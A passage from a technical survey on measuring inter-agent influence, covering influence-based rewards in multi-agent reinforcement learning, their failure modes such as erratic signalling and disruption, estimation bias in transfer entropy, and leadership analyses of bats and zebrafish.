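While A gets more reward for one signal than the other, it gains by sending that signal more often. This moves B's average behaviour closer to B's response to that signal, which lowers the signal's reward until the two rewards are equal. In this example, that happens at q = 0.5, where R equals the channel's capacity.

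The game's own reward can limit this. Suppose "go" is always the right signal, A loses one point for each needless "stop", and each bit of influence is worth β points. A does best by signalling "stop" in about 24% of rounds if β is 1, and in 6% if β is 0.5. Below about 0.39, the bonus never makes up for the lost points, so A signals "go" every time.

This calculation doesn't consider why A varies its signals, so an A that chooses them by coin toss can earn as much as one that signals where the apples are. If B is still learning, it may stop following the coin tosses because it gains nothing from them, which would end A's reward. But A can keep earning the reward by repeatedly stepping into B's path, since B can't learn to ignore that.

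### Erratic action, disruption and false influence

A can also earn an influence reward by disrupting B, which is a different failure from erratic signalling. When A blocks, crowds or distracts B, B really does behave differently, but nobody benefits. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a team of agents chasing prey, where one agent forces a teammate off its route and leaves the team worse placed to catch anything. The example is invented, not recorded from trained agents.

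A can also earn the reward without affecting B at all, if a learned model of B wrongly predicts an effect. This can't happen when the calculation uses B's exact policy. If B tosses a coin whatever A does, B's probabilities are the same after every action, so they equal the average and the reward is zero. Noise in B's behaviour only makes the reward harder to earn. If B obeys A six times in ten, for example, A can average at most 0.029 bits.

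A model fitted to only a few rounds can reward A for influence it doesn't have. Suppose the coin-tossing B happens to go in seven of ten rounds after "go" and in four of ten after "stop". If A sends both signals equally often, a model that treated those frequencies as B's true probabilities would give A an average reward of 0.067 bits. Errors like this don't cancel out, because the average reward can't be negative.

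The evidence for the three failures is uneven. Erratic action follows from the formula, but none of the experiments below showed an agent doing it. The evidence for disruption is only indirect, and comes from agents that did better when their reward favoured influence that coincided with success. False influence is the only failure shown to make agents perform worse than agents with no influence reward.

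### The value of an interaction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, wanted agents to help each other explore places where the task hardly ever gives a reward. One of their two methods, exploration via information-theoretic influence (EITI), rewards A when its behaviour makes B's next state more likely. If a now stands for A's state and action together, b for B's state and action, and s′ for B's next state, the reward is

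log₂ [p(s′ | a, b) / p(s′ | b)]

Both forecasts already include B's action, so EITI measures only A's effect on the *outcome* of that action. A earns nothing for its signal in the go-or-stop game, which affects only B's choice, but it does earn a reward for opening a door for B. Suppose the door opens only while A stands on a switch, and A is on it one in ten times that B tries to get through. When B succeeds, A earns log₂ (1/0.1) = 3.32 bits, even if the room behind the door is empty.

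The other method, exploration via decision-theoretic influence (EDTI), tries to leave out the empty rooms. It uses a quantity called value of interaction, which compares the rewards B can expect given what A is doing with those B could expect if A's behaviour were averaged out. The part of the training reward that deals with B's next state is

γ [1 − p(s′ | b) / p(s′ | a, b)] V

V is the total reward B can expect from the new state onwards, and γ is a discount on future rewards. In the door example the bracketed term is 0.9, so, ignoring the discount, A earns 900 points if the room is worth 1,000 to B and nothing if the room is worthless. V also includes a curiosity bonus for states B has rarely visited, so every new door looks valuable at first, but the useless ones lose their value as the bonus fades.

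Wang and colleagues tested this in a maze with four rooms. A switch in the left room opened the doors to all three rooms on the right, and each of those rooms had a switch for its own door. The agents earned 1,000 points for reaching the upper right room, so only two of the six pairings of switch and door mattered. After 7,400 training updates, EITI still rewarded the agents equally for all three doors. EDTI's reward picked out the two useful pairings, and its agents learned the task better.

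In a simpler maze with one door, where both switches were useful, EITI was faster than EDTI, and its reward singled out the switches within 100 updates rather than 2,100. The social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, with a curiosity bonus added, didn't learn the winning strategy within 9,000 updates. This is not very surprising, because their reward is for changing another agent's choices and the maze required opening a door.

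Neither method removes the advantage of rarity. If A stood on the switch every time B tried the door, the two forecasts would be identical and both measures of A's effect would be zero, however much B depended on A. In practice the reward fades slowly, because Wang and colleagues estimated the probabilities from counts over all of training, including the earlier times when A was elsewhere.

EDTI's formula doesn't rule out disruption either, because it multiplies by the value of the state B ends up in rather than by what B gained or lost. Suppose B normally gets through a doorway nine times in ten. Getting through is worth 1,000 points, and staying put is worth 200 because B can try again later. Leaving the doorway clear earns A 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 points, while blocking it earns 0.9 × 200 = 180. The formula alone would therefore favour blocking, though the team's own reward would discourage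 it and Wang and colleagues report no such behaviour.

Once the reward includes value, it no longer measures influence. It is measured in points rather than bits, and an agent that decides whether B may enter a hundred worthless rooms scores zero for all of them. Ignoring that control is sensible when training a team, but it would be a serious omission in a measure of one agent's power over another.

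### Rewarding the situation instead of the action

A more direct way to prevent erratic behaviour is to stop using A's own policy as the baseline. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called SCIC. In each situation, SCIC calculates the mutual information between a hypothetical action by A, drawn uniformly at random, and B's next state. A receives this amount as its influence reward whichever action it actually takes.

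In the go-or-stop game, with B's going or stopping as the next state, the reward is 0.531 bits per round, even if A signals "go" every time. A no longer earns any bonus for rare actions.

Du and colleagues justify the random draw with a lemma. If A's action affects B's next state under one policy that gives every action some chance, it does so under all such policies, so a uniform draw is enough to detect the effect. The lemma covers only whether influence exists, and the amount of influence in bits still depends on the choice of a uniform draw.

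In a test with five agents chasing prey, sampling A's actions from stored training data instead led to clearly worse performance. Stored data mix actions from many old versions of A's policy, so they are a poor basis for estimating a causal effect.

SCIC rewards an agent for being in a position to affect others. Du and colleagues give the example of a robot that is close to another and in its path, and so has a strong influence on it whatever it does next. That position is also the best one for obstructing the other robot. They describe SCIC as leading agents to states where they can affect others positively, but mutual information does not distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, so only the task's own reward can make the first robot step aside. They also had to keep the influence reward small, with 0.01 working best of the weights they tried (0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5).

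SCIC therefore still measures influence, including influence that A has but does not use. It addresses the problem of erratic action but not that of disruption.

### An advantage gate

Yu and colleagues try to deal with disruption directly in MAGIC, which compares the action A has just taken with up to 64 randomly chosen alternatives. A learned model of the game predicts what would follow each action, usually for three steps, with all the agents following their current policies after the first. A's influence is the average distance between its teammates' predicted futures after the real action and after the alternatives. These futures consist of features such as position, speed and health.

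This score isn't in bits, and it doesn't depend on how often A takes an action. If A has only two actions, each is the other's only alternative, so both earn the same score. With more actions, the ones with unusually large consequences earn the most, so the score favours drastic behaviour over rare behaviour.

MAGIC then multiplies the score by a gate between 0 and 1, which depends on how well the step turned out for the team:

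advantage = team reward + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

The gate is near 1 when the advantage is well above its average and near 0 when it is well below. A keeps 73% of its influence reward when the advantage is one standard deviation above average, and 27% when it is one below. Harmful influence therefore earns less, but A is penalised for it only if the team's own reward falls.

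All agents share one gate, so A could still collect most of its reward by crowding B while a third agent catches the prey. Yu and colleagues tested a separate gate for each agent, but this scored 55.9 in Predator Prey, the chasing game, compared with 57.6 for the shared gate and 47.3 for no gate.

They also reran the earlier methods on the same learning algorithm, in three tasks where agents move around a plane. The scores are average team returns over five random seeds, and higher is better even where they are negative:

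| Method | Predator Prey | Cooperative Navigation | Cooperative Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No influence reward | 34.1 | −24.5 | −2.3 |
| Social influence reward | 42.9 | −23.9 | −1.3 |
| SCIC | 45.4 | −22.8 | −1.1 |
| MAGIC | 57.6 | −18.8 | −0.7 |

The original social influence reward beats the baseline in all three tasks, a better result than in later tests on Cleanup and Harvest. One likely reason is that the agents in these three tasks share a team reward, so an agent that disrupts a teammate also lowers its own reward.

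On six maps of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each agent controls one soldier, MAGIC won 86.0% of battles on average, SCIC 78.1% and the baseline 73.3%. Removing the gate on three of the maps lowered MAGIC's average from 88.8% to 84.4%, still above the baseline's 75.6% on those maps, so rewarding influence indiscriminately still helped overall. The gate's extra gain is consistent with it discouraging disruption, but nobody counted how often agents got in each other's way.

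The evidence about false influence is more direct. Yu and colleagues added random noise to positions and speeds in Predator Prey, which made the effects of an action harder to predict:

| Noise level | No influence reward | SCIC | MAGIC without gate | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.1 | 45.4 | 47.3 | 57.6 |
| 0.05 | 32.8 | 43.1 | 49.5 | 55.2 |
| 0.15 | 28.5 | 36.7 | 39.4 | 46.3 |
| 0.30 | 21.4 | 23.2 | 14.2 | 22.8 |

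At the highest noise level, agents with the ungated reward did worse than agents with no influence reward (14.2 against 21.4), though with five seeds and standard deviations of 6.8 and 4.5, the gap isn't conclusive. By then the model was barely better than chance at separating actions with large effects from actions with small ones, scoring 0.54 where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Much of the influence A was rewarded for therefore existed only in the model's errors. Agents with the gated reward stayed close to the baseline, which Yu and colleagues take as evidence that the gate limits the damage.

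MAGIC's other results are less reassuring. When it predicted further ahead in StarCraft, its model's errors accumulated, and the average win rate on the three maps fell from 88.8% at three steps to 74.7% at eight and 68.2% at ten, below the 75.6% that agents achieved with no influence reward. Deliberately corrupting the model on one map cut the win rate from 95.6% to 82.4%, below the baseline of 90.5%. The gate was on in all these tests, but it can't recognise false influence, because a step may go well for the team even when the model's prediction about A is nonsense.

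A small weight gives some protection against every failure, as it did in the go-or-stop game. Yu and colleagues prove that the best policy for the task remains the best under their combined reward if it beats every other policy by more than the maximum total influence reward. With their settings for the three tasks in the first table, that maximum is 25 points of discounted return. The guarantee has little practical use because most tasks have many policies that are only slightly worse than the best.

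MAGIC's distance score still measures influence, at least where the model is accurate, but the gated reward mixes influence with success. To earn the same reward, an effect in a bad step (one standard deviation below average) has to be 2.7 times as large as an effect in a good step (one standard deviation above average).

### Influence on things instead of agents

Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worry about a different kind of waste. Agents may have plenty of influence but scatter it over too many targets to achieve anything. Their method, FIM, divides the state of the game into features, such as the position of a box or the health of an enemy, and measures the team's influence on each:

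influence on a feature = Σ over agents (size of its predicted change − average size if that agent acted at random)

Because the comparison is with random action, an agent that acts at random contributes zero on average. Erratic behaviour, which was the best strategy under the original reward, therefore earns nothing by itself.

FIM then adds two weights. One grows with the team's recent influence on the same feature, which encourages agents to keep influencing that feature. The other is larger for features whose changes have low entropy, meaning that the changes hardly vary under the team's current behaviour.

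Suppose two agents each choose among five moves, and a heavy box moves one square only if both push it the same way. If one agent pushed and the other acted at random, the box would move 0.2 squares on average, so each agent contributes 0.8 and their joint influence is 1.6. Ignoring discounting and the weight for rarely changing features, the first push earns 1.6, the second 2.56 and the third 5.12. If the agents switched to another box for the third push, that push would earn only 1.6.

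Park and colleagues tested FIM on a task like this, with two agents and two boxes. The agents got 100 points if either box reached a wall and lost 1 point if they ran out of time. Of the methods compared, only FIM solved the task, and it failed when the researchers removed either weight. An earlier method that targeted the same features also failed, which suggests that targeting the right features isn't enough without persistence.

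FIM also had the highest success rates in StarCraft and in a football simulation. Part of that lead may come from tuning, since Park and colleagues chose FIM's settings through their own tests and ran the other methods using the original developers' code.

FIM still rewards rarity, but in changes to the game's features rather than in A's actions. This works well when the features that seldom change are the ones the team must change to complete the task, as with the boxes. But FIM's influence reward doesn't depend on whether a feature matters to the task, so two agents could also earn it by pushing an irrelevant heavy boulder.

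The measure also does not depend on the direction of a change. In StarCraft, FIM came to give extra weight to the health of the team's own soldiers because they had been avoiding battle and their health rarely changed. Park and colleagues see this as encouraging the soldiers to fight, but the formula gives the same credit for a teammate's injury as for its recovery.

In football, the weight often fell on the opposing goalkeeper's position, and the agents learned to disrupt the keeper's play, which gave them more chances to score. This disruption was useful because its target was an opponent. FIM doesn't distinguish between opponents and other targets, or identify which agent influenced which. It measures a team's effect on its surroundings, of which other agents are only one part.

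## Estimating influence from limited data and learned models of other agents

So far we have mostly assumed that we know the exact probabilities. In practice we have a record of limited length, or a model learned from one, and estimates from either tend to show influence that isn't there.

Suppose A and B toss fair coins and ignore each other, so the true transfer entropy is zero. The simplest estimate, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequency of each combination of actions as its true probability. Chance differences in B's behaviour then count as information from A, as they do with a model fitted to only a few rounds, and these errors don't cancel out. *Statistical inference of lead-lag at various timescales between asynchronous time series* (2022) describes the apparent improvement in the forecast as over-fitting of sampling error.

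### How much simple counting overstates influence

Barnett and Bossomaier (2012), in *Transfer Entropy as a Log-likelihood Ratio*, worked out how large this error is in long records. It depends on how many extra probabilities we have to estimate when we add A's past to the forecast of B. If both agents have m actions and we use k steps of history for each, the number of extra parameters is

d = (m − 1) mᵏ (mᵏ − 1)

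With no true influence, the estimate in bits multiplied by 2N ln 2 follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard distribution in statistics whose average here is d. N is the number of rounds we forecast. The average false transfer entropy is therefore

d / (2N ln 2) bits

With two actions and one step of history, forecasting B from its own past takes 2 probabilities and forecasting it from both pasts takes 4, so d = 2. In 100 rounds, the average false transfer entropy is 2 / (200 × 0.693) = 0.014 bits. That is small, but it grows quickly with longer histories:

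| Steps of history for each agent | Extra parameters | False transfer entropy in 1,000 rounds, by the formula | Rounds needed to reduce it to 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.001 | 140 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.009 | 870 |
| 3 | 56 | 0.040 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 240 | 0.173 | 17,000 |
| 5 | 992 | 0.716 | 72,000 |

The formula is inaccurate in the last row. Two agents have 1,024 possible joint histories of five steps, so a record of 1,000 rounds contains less than one example of each on average. In about 38% of rounds, the joint history occurs nowhere else in the record, so B's next action looks completely predictable. Calculating the average directly gives about 0.61 bits, compared with 0.72 from the formula. Both figures exceed the 0.531 bits for a B that actually obeys A nine times in ten.

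The error also grows with the number of actions. Eight actions and two steps of history add 28,224 parameters, and reducing the error to 0.01 bits then takes about two million rounds. Shortening the history isn't a reliable fix, because leaving out part of B's past can also make the estimate show influence where there is none.

When A really does influence B, random error usually matters more than this bias. Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou (2015) prove in *Estimating the Directed Information and Testing for Causality* that the estimate is roughly normally distributed around the true value, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. When A has no influence, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N. In the delayed game, where B obeys the last signal nine times in ten, the standard deviation is about 0.95/√N bits. The estimate will usually be within 0.19 bits of 0.531 after 100 rounds,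 and within 0.019 bits after 10,000.

These are approximations for long records, and a strict guarantee requires far more data. *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information* (2013) gives intervals that hold for any probabilities if the rounds are independent and the number of possible actions is known. For two agents with two actions each, its general formula requires roughly 270,000 rounds to guarantee an error below 0.1 bits with 95% confidence. Under the normal approximation, about 350 rounds appear to be enough in the original go-or-stop game.

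### Significance tests and shuffled data

A significance test gives the probability of an estimate at least as large as the observed one if A had no influence. Kontoyiannis and Skoularidou show that the plug-in estimate is proportional to the statistic from a standard test of whether A's past improves the forecast of B. With two actions, one step of history and 100 rounds, only one in twenty pairs of unrelated agents gives an estimate above 0.043 bits.

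When the record is too short for this approximation, we can shuffle the data instead. We keep B's record intact, put A's histories in a random order and calculate the transfer entropy again. Repeating this a thousand times shows the range of estimates we would get if any link between the agents were accidental. The average of the shuffled values also estimates the bias, which we can subtract from the original transfer entropy estimate.

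Testing many pairs or time lags produces false positives unless we raise the threshold. Twenty agents form 380 ordered pairs, so about 19 pairs would pass a 5% test by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* (2017) does this for 50 time lags. For 380 pairs and 100 rounds, the correction raises the threshold from 0.043 to 0.129 bits. If B obeys A seven times in ten, the true transfer entropy is 0.119 bits, so the corrected test would miss the influence about half the time.

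Shuffling tests only whether the link between the two records is accidental. In the game where a hidden coin drives both agents, shuffling A's signals destroys their match with B's actions, so the estimate falls from 1 bit to almost nothing. The real record passes the test easily, although A has no influence on B. The test also can't detect that we used too short a history for B. If B tends to repeat its own action from two rounds earlier and A copies B, using one step of history gives a false estimate of 0.531 bits, which is still highly significant.

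Nor does significance mean that the influence is large. In a million rounds, anything above about 0.000004 bits passes the test.

### What the main estimators assume

Most estimators need less data than simple counting because they assume more about the agents. If the actions are continuous and B responds to them linearly with normally distributed noise, adding five steps of A's past requires only 5 extra coefficients, while counting binary actions requires 992 extra probabilities. With 1,000 rounds of data, the linear model's average false transfer entropy is less than 0.004 bits, but the model misses any influence that isn't linear.

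Tsur and colleagues describe a similar estimator for recordings of nerve cells. It penalises the model for every coefficient, and if the best model has no coefficients for the source, the estimated influence is zero. Simple counting almost never gives an estimate of zero.

Nearest-neighbour methods are often used for continuous data such as positions and speeds. Barnett and Bossomaier warn that dividing such data into bins is very inefficient, and that the estimate may not improve steadily as the bins get finer. A nearest-neighbour method takes each moment and finds the few others most similar to it in A's past, B's past and B's next step together. It then counts how many moments fall within the same distance as those neighbours when we ignore A's past, when we ignore B's next step, and when we ignore both. If A's past helps to predict B, moments that match in both pasts will match in B's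 next step more often than moments that match in B's past alone.

These methods assume that the probabilities hardly change within each small neighbourhood. Every extra step of history adds dimensions, which pushes the neighbours further away and makes the assumption less plausible.

**Context-tree weighting** avoids choosing a single history length by taking a weighted average of forecasts from short and long histories. Each node of the tree stands for a recent sequence of actions, called a context, and stores counts of what came next. The weights shift towards longer contexts only if they predict better. *Universal Estimation of Directed Information* (Jiao, Permuter and colleagues, 2012) uses this method to build four estimators of directed information for agents with a limited set of actions.

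At each node, the probability of an action is

(times the action followed this context + ½) / (times this context occurred + m/2)

If B has two possible actions and chose "go" the only time a context occurred, the forecast gives "go" a probability of 1.5/2 = 0.75, while the plug-in estimate would give it 1. One of the four estimators makes two such forecasts, one with A's record and one without it, and averages the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, so its estimate can't be negative. Two of the others subtract one estimated entropy from another and can give negative estimates.

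The method still assumes that the agents' behaviour follows the same probabilities throughout the record. In their simulations, Jiao and colleagues also made the tree deeper than the longest memory in the data. *Task-driven intra- and interarea communications in primate cerebral cortex* (2014), which applied the method to brain recordings, states both assumptions explicitly.

Many estimators of directed information also assume that B's own record has a short memory. Schamberg and Coleman prove that when A influences B, this assumption is almost never exactly true, even if the two records together have a short memory. The main exceptions are cases like the delayed game, where A's actions are independent of each other and only one of them affects each of B's actions.

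Jiao and colleagues tried their estimators on daily share prices from 1990 to 2011. They found substantial influence of the Dow Jones index in New York on the Hang Seng index in Hong Kong, and little in the other direction. But Hong Kong is closed while New York trades, so news that arrives during those hours moves the Dow Jones first, and a better estimator doesn't remove this common cause.

**Neural estimators** make the fewest assumptions about the form of the influence. One kind trains a network to tell real pairs of records from deliberately mismatched ones, and the better it does this, the higher the estimate. In a 2026 survey, Tsur and colleagues say that estimators with fewer assumptions generally need more data and computation and have weaker guarantees. They also describe pairing an estimating network with a second network that learns which behaviour by the source gives the highest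 estimate. This could show how much influence the source is capable of, but the second network may also find behaviour for which the first network's estimate is wrong.

### A limit on what data can guarantee

Neural estimators often use a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p ‖ q) ≥ average of f under p − ln (average of eᶠ under q)

This is in nats, each about 1.44 bits. p describes real pairs, q describes mismatched ones, and f is the score the network gives a pair. The estimator adjusts f to maximize the right-hand side, with the aim of getting close to the true value.

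In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) explain why this is risky. Suppose the network gives every real pair in the data a score of F and every sampled mismatched pair a score of 0. The estimate is then F, which could be very large. But an outcome with a probability of 1/N has at least a one in four chance of never appearing in N samples. If one in N mismatched pairs actually scores F, the second term is at least F − ln N, and the true value of the bound is at most ln N. An estimator that is guaranteed not to overstate the divergence has to allow for these unseen pairs.

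They then prove a limit that applies to every method. Suppose a method promises, with 99% confidence and for any probabilities whatsoever, that the mutual information is at least some number. With N independent samples, where N is 50 or more, that number will almost always be below

2 ln N + 5 nats

A thousand samples can't guarantee more than about 27 bits of mutual information, and a million can't guarantee more than 47. Guaranteeing 100 bits would take around 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) likewise states that the number of samples has to grow exponentially with the mutual information. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof behind MINE, a well-known neural estimator whose developers had claimed that far fewer samples would be enough.

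The limit matters when each sample is a long message or a whole conversation, but not when it is a single choice between "go" and "stop", which can't carry more than 1 bit. We can avoid the limit by making further assumptions. For example, if we assume that every round follows the same rule, we can estimate the influence per round and multiply by the number of rounds.

An estimate can also be accurate without a guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest training one model to predict B without A's record and another to predict B with it, then subtracting the second model's average error from the first's. Each average error is an upper bound on an entropy, but the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound on A's influence, because training the first model poorly makes the estimate too high and training the second poorly makes it too low.

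### Learning a model of another agent

An agent that has to estimate its own influence during training faces the same problem. In the version of the social influence reward that needs no access to other agents' networks, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a second set of network layers, called a model of other agents. A's model predicts each agent's next action from A's observations, A's memory and the actions all agents have just taken.

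A trains the model on the actions it observes. The penalty for each prediction, called the cross-entropy loss, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the action B took. A probability of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.15 bits, and a probability of 0.1 gives 3.32 bits. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match B's true probabilities.

A then runs the model with each action it could have taken and uses the predictions in place of B's actual policy. Because the model predicts B's action at the next time step, all the agents can influence each other without creating a causal loop.

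Jaques and colleagues argue that holding fixed what A sees and remembers is enough to rule out a common cause, because anything that drives both agents can affect A's choice only through that information, which the model takes as input. But the argument assumes that the model is accurate, and A has to guess much of what determines B's behaviour, including B's memory and how the world will change before B acts.

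Training also does little to make the model learn rare effects. If a model ignores A's action but otherwise predicts B perfectly, its loss exceeds the minimum by exactly the mutual information between A's action and B's, given A's view. If A signals "go" 99% of the time and B obeys nine times in ten, the difference is only 0.025 bits per round, so the model could predict B almost as well as possible and still be useless for estimating influence.

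Jaques and colleagues recognised that an inaccurate model would make the rewards noisy, so they rewarded A only for influencing agents it could see, since the model should predict those better. They acknowledged that this might encourage agents to stay close together, but thought it reasonable because people also like company.

Counting influence only while B is in sight may be acceptable in a training reward, but it distorts a measure of influence. If A frightens B into leaving, A's measured influence drops to zero as soon as B is out of sight, even if B stays away because of A. The model's predictions about B can also be wrong while B is in sight.

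### Actions the source never takes

Even a model that predicts B's recorded behaviour perfectly may be wrong about what B would do if A behaved differently. In the hidden-coin game, for example, A's signal always matches the coin, so two models fit the record equally well even if it includes the coin:

| Coin and A's signal | In the record? | B follows the coin | B follows A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, go | Yes | B goes | B goes |
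| Tails, stop | Yes | B stops | B stops |
| Heads, stop | Never | B goes | B stops |
| Tails, go | Never | B stops | B goes |

A neural network will give an answer for "heads, stop", but because that combination never occurs in the record, the answer depends only on how the network generalises. A longer record of the same behaviour doesn't help. As Janzing and colleagues point out, observation can't reveal the effects of combinations that never occur, even if we know the whole causal diagram.

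The social influence reward is zero under both models because it gives no weight to actions that A never takes. It therefore doesn't depend on predictions about those actions, but it also doesn't measure whether A *could* influence B. If we weight A's two signals equally, as SCIC does, the influence is 0 bits under the model where B follows the coin and 1 bit under the model where B follows A. Channel capacity also depends on which model we use. Measures of what an agent could do therefore depend most on predictions that its past behaviour can't test.

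The influence of rare actions is nearly as difficult to estimate. Suppose A sends "stop" 10 times in 1,000 rounds to the B that obeys nine times in ten. The correct influence reward is 2.44 bits. If B happens to obey all ten times, which has a 35% chance, a model that learned those frequencies would give 3.20 bits. If B obeys eight times, the model would give 1.89 bits.

A can remedy this by trying the missing actions, preferably at random so that nothing else explains B's response. That is easy in a simulation but slow if the trials are rare. If A sends "stop" in 1% of rounds, it takes about 10,000 rounds to collect 100 examples. With people or expensive machines, some actions may be too harmful to try at all. Martínez-Sánchez and colleagues add that an intervention can push a system out of its natural state, so that we no longer measure its normal behaviour.

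### Agents that are still learning

Almost all these methods assume that the agents' policies stay the same throughout the record. When agents are learning, they don't.

Suppose B obeys A's signals nine times in ten for 500 rounds, then does the opposite nine times in ten for another 500. A's influence is 0.531 bits per round in each half. Over the whole record, B matches the signal half the time, so a plug-in estimate with one step of history is close to zero.

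Learning can also make agents appear to influence each other when they don't. Suppose A and B ignore each other, and each goes in 10% of rounds during the first half of training and 90% during the second, because both have learned that going earns more reward. A's last action then helps predict B's next one, because it is evidence of which half of training they are in. With one step of history, the transfer entropy over the whole record is 0.091 bits, about 20 times the 5% significance threshold for 1,000 rounds. Shuffling A's record within each half would reveal the mistake, but ordinary shuffling doesn't, because it mixes the two halves together.

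The usual response to changing behaviour is to estimate influence in a sliding window, a short stretch of the record in which behaviour hardly changes. But estimates from short stretches have more bias and random error, as Schamberg and Coleman note. They instead use forecasters that update after every round, and prove limits on how far the resulting estimate can be from the one that the best forecasters of a chosen type would give. These limits are of little use if no forecaster of that type describes the agents well.

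A learned model of B has a similar problem. It learns from B's earlier behaviour, so A can keep earning a reward for influence that B has since learned to resist. Jaques and colleagues mention another method, LOLA, in which an agent models how its own policy changes what another agent learns. A measure based only on B's next action leaves out this kind of influence.

If the agents are software, a simpler solution is to save copies of both at one point in training, turn off learning in the copies, and run them for as many rounds as we need. The result describes their influence only at that point, so we would have to repeat the process to see how the influence changes during training.

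### What a credible estimate should report

An estimate of influence in bits is hard to interpret without knowing how much data was used and what the estimate would be if A had no influence. For the delayed game, a useful report might give 0.53 bits per round from A to B, with a 95% interval of 0.51 to 0.55, based on 10,000 rounds with both policies fixed and one step of history for each agent. It would also include the average estimate after shuffling A's record, 0.0001 bits, and show that the estimate from B to A is no larger than its own shuffled values.

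Researchers should also report how many pairs, time lags and history lengths they tried, and whether a longer history for B changes the result. The interval covers only random error, so it doesn't account for error from a history that is too short or from an unrecorded common cause. If the researchers set A's actions themselves, they should say so, because the estimate is then much more likely to measure influence and not just prediction.

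A learned model can predict B's behavior accurately on average without having learned how A's actions affect B. Researchers should therefore also force A to take some actions at random and compare B's responses with the model's predictions, separately for each action. They can also run the whole procedure on a copy of B that receives no information from A, for which the estimated influence should be close to zero. They should list the actions that A never took and mark their effects as unknown.

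## Leaders and followers in animal and human groups

Researchers who study animals can seldom make one of them turn left and watch what the others do. They usually have only a recording of where each animal went. According to *Anatomy of Leadership in Collective Behaviour* (2018), most attempts to find a leader in such recordings have looked for the animal in front, the animal that starts a movement, or the animal whose changes of direction the others repeat after a delay. A newer approach compares transfer entropy in the two directions:

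Net(A → B) = T(A → B) − T(B → A)

If this net transfer entropy is clearly positive, A counts as the leader. In the delayed game, where B obeys A's last signal nine times in ten, it is 0.531 bits. It is zero both when the agents ignore each other and when they follow each other equally closely.

### From flight paths to a score

In *A transfer entropy analysis of leader-follower interactions in flying bats*, Orange and Abaid (2015) looked for leaders in ten pairs of wild bats. They filmed the bats with six cameras along a 12-metre stretch of cave in Jinan, China, and reconstructed each bat's path in three dimensions.

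Estimating transfer entropy from all three coordinates would have taken far more data than they had, so they reduced each path to its curvature, which measures how sharply the bat is turning. The choice of variable can determine whether a study finds information transfer. *Effects of Echolocation Calls on the Interactions of Bat Pairs*, a thesis on gray bats, found evidence of it in the bats' speed and turning but none in their heading.

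Orange and Abaid then sorted the curvatures into ten bins and sampled them 40 times a second. They chose this rate because bats of that size beat their wings about ten times a second and can call about four times per beat. To measure the influence of the front bat on the rear one, they tried a delay of one time step and a longer delay equal to the distance between the bats divided by the rear bat's speed. The longer delay is roughly the time the rear bat needs to reach where the front bat was, and it ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 seconds.

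For comparison, Orange and Abaid calculated transfer entropy between bats from different pairs, which had flown at different times and couldn't have influenced each other. Average transfer entropy was highest from front to rear with the longer delay, and about the same in the other three cases (front to rear with the short delay, rear to front, and mismatched bats). None of the differences was statistically significant, with p-values of 0.30 or more for the comparisons with the longer delay. They suggest that 12 pairs might have been enough for a significant result, which seems very optimistic.

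The recordings were also very short. A pair qualified if both bats were in view for 50 frames, which is less than a second. At 40 data points per second, even 100 frames give only about 67 points, fewer than the 100 combinations that ten bins allow for the two bats' last values. So it is not surprising that bats that never met appeared to share as much information as some real pairs.

The cave is another problem, which a larger sample wouldn't remove. If its shape makes bats turn at a certain point, the rear bat will turn there about half a second after the front bat, whether or not it is following. The longer delay lines up the two paths at such points. Orange and Abaid argue that the paths varied a lot between pairs but were similar within each pair, which suggests that the bats were responding to each other. But they used random delays for the mismatched bats. A stricter control would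 have matched bats from different pairs at the same place in the cave.

Using a single score for a whole flight also assumes that the leader stays the same. If each bat leads for half of a flight, the net transfer entropy over the whole flight could be close to zero. The data from *Sensorimotor strategies for rapid leadership takeover in flying echolocating bats* (Pradhan et al., 2025) distinguish flights in which the bats switched leaders from flights in which they didn't.

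### Pairs with a known leader

Nobody knew which of the cave bats was leading, so even a significant result couldn't have shown that the method was right. Researchers need to test it on pairs in which they already know who leads.

Butail, Mwaffo and Porfiri (2016), in *Model-free information-theoretic approach to infer leadership in pairs of zebrafish*, fitted a model of swimming to recordings of 17 pairs of zebrafish. In the model, each fish turns at random and also steers towards its partner and aligns with it, with adjustable strengths. To simulate a leader, they set both strengths to zero for one fish, so that it ignored its partner. They simulated 100 pairs with a leader and 100 in which the two fish responded to each other equally strongly.

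Each simulation lasted two minutes, and sampling it every 0.2 seconds gave about 600 data points. The variable was the sine of each fish's heading, which avoids a false jump between 359° and 1° but gives headings of 30° and 150° the same value. A method was correct if it identified whether the pair had a leader and, if so, which fish it was.

Net transfer entropy was right for 87.5% of the pairs. Delay correlation, the main simpler method, was right for 72.5%. It shifts one animal's record in time against the other's to find the delay at which they match best, and the animal whose movements come first counts as the leader. A third method, based on whose sudden turns come first, was right for 53.5%. Calling every pair leaderless would have been right for 50%.

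These figures would probably be lower for real fish. Butail and colleagues chose the bin width and thresholds that worked best on the same 200 pairs. They also gave the followers the strongest attraction and the strongest alignment found in any real fish, although these came from two different fish. According to the fitted model, all 34 real fish aligned with their partners to some extent, so no real pair had a leader as indifferent as the simulated ones.

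When Butail and colleagues varied the strengths of alignment and attraction, net transfer entropy rose with alignment (a correlation of 0.56) but not significantly with attraction. Net transfer entropy can therefore help identify a leader, but it isn't an accurate measure of how strongly the other fish respond. The delay found by delay correlation wasn't significantly related to either strength.

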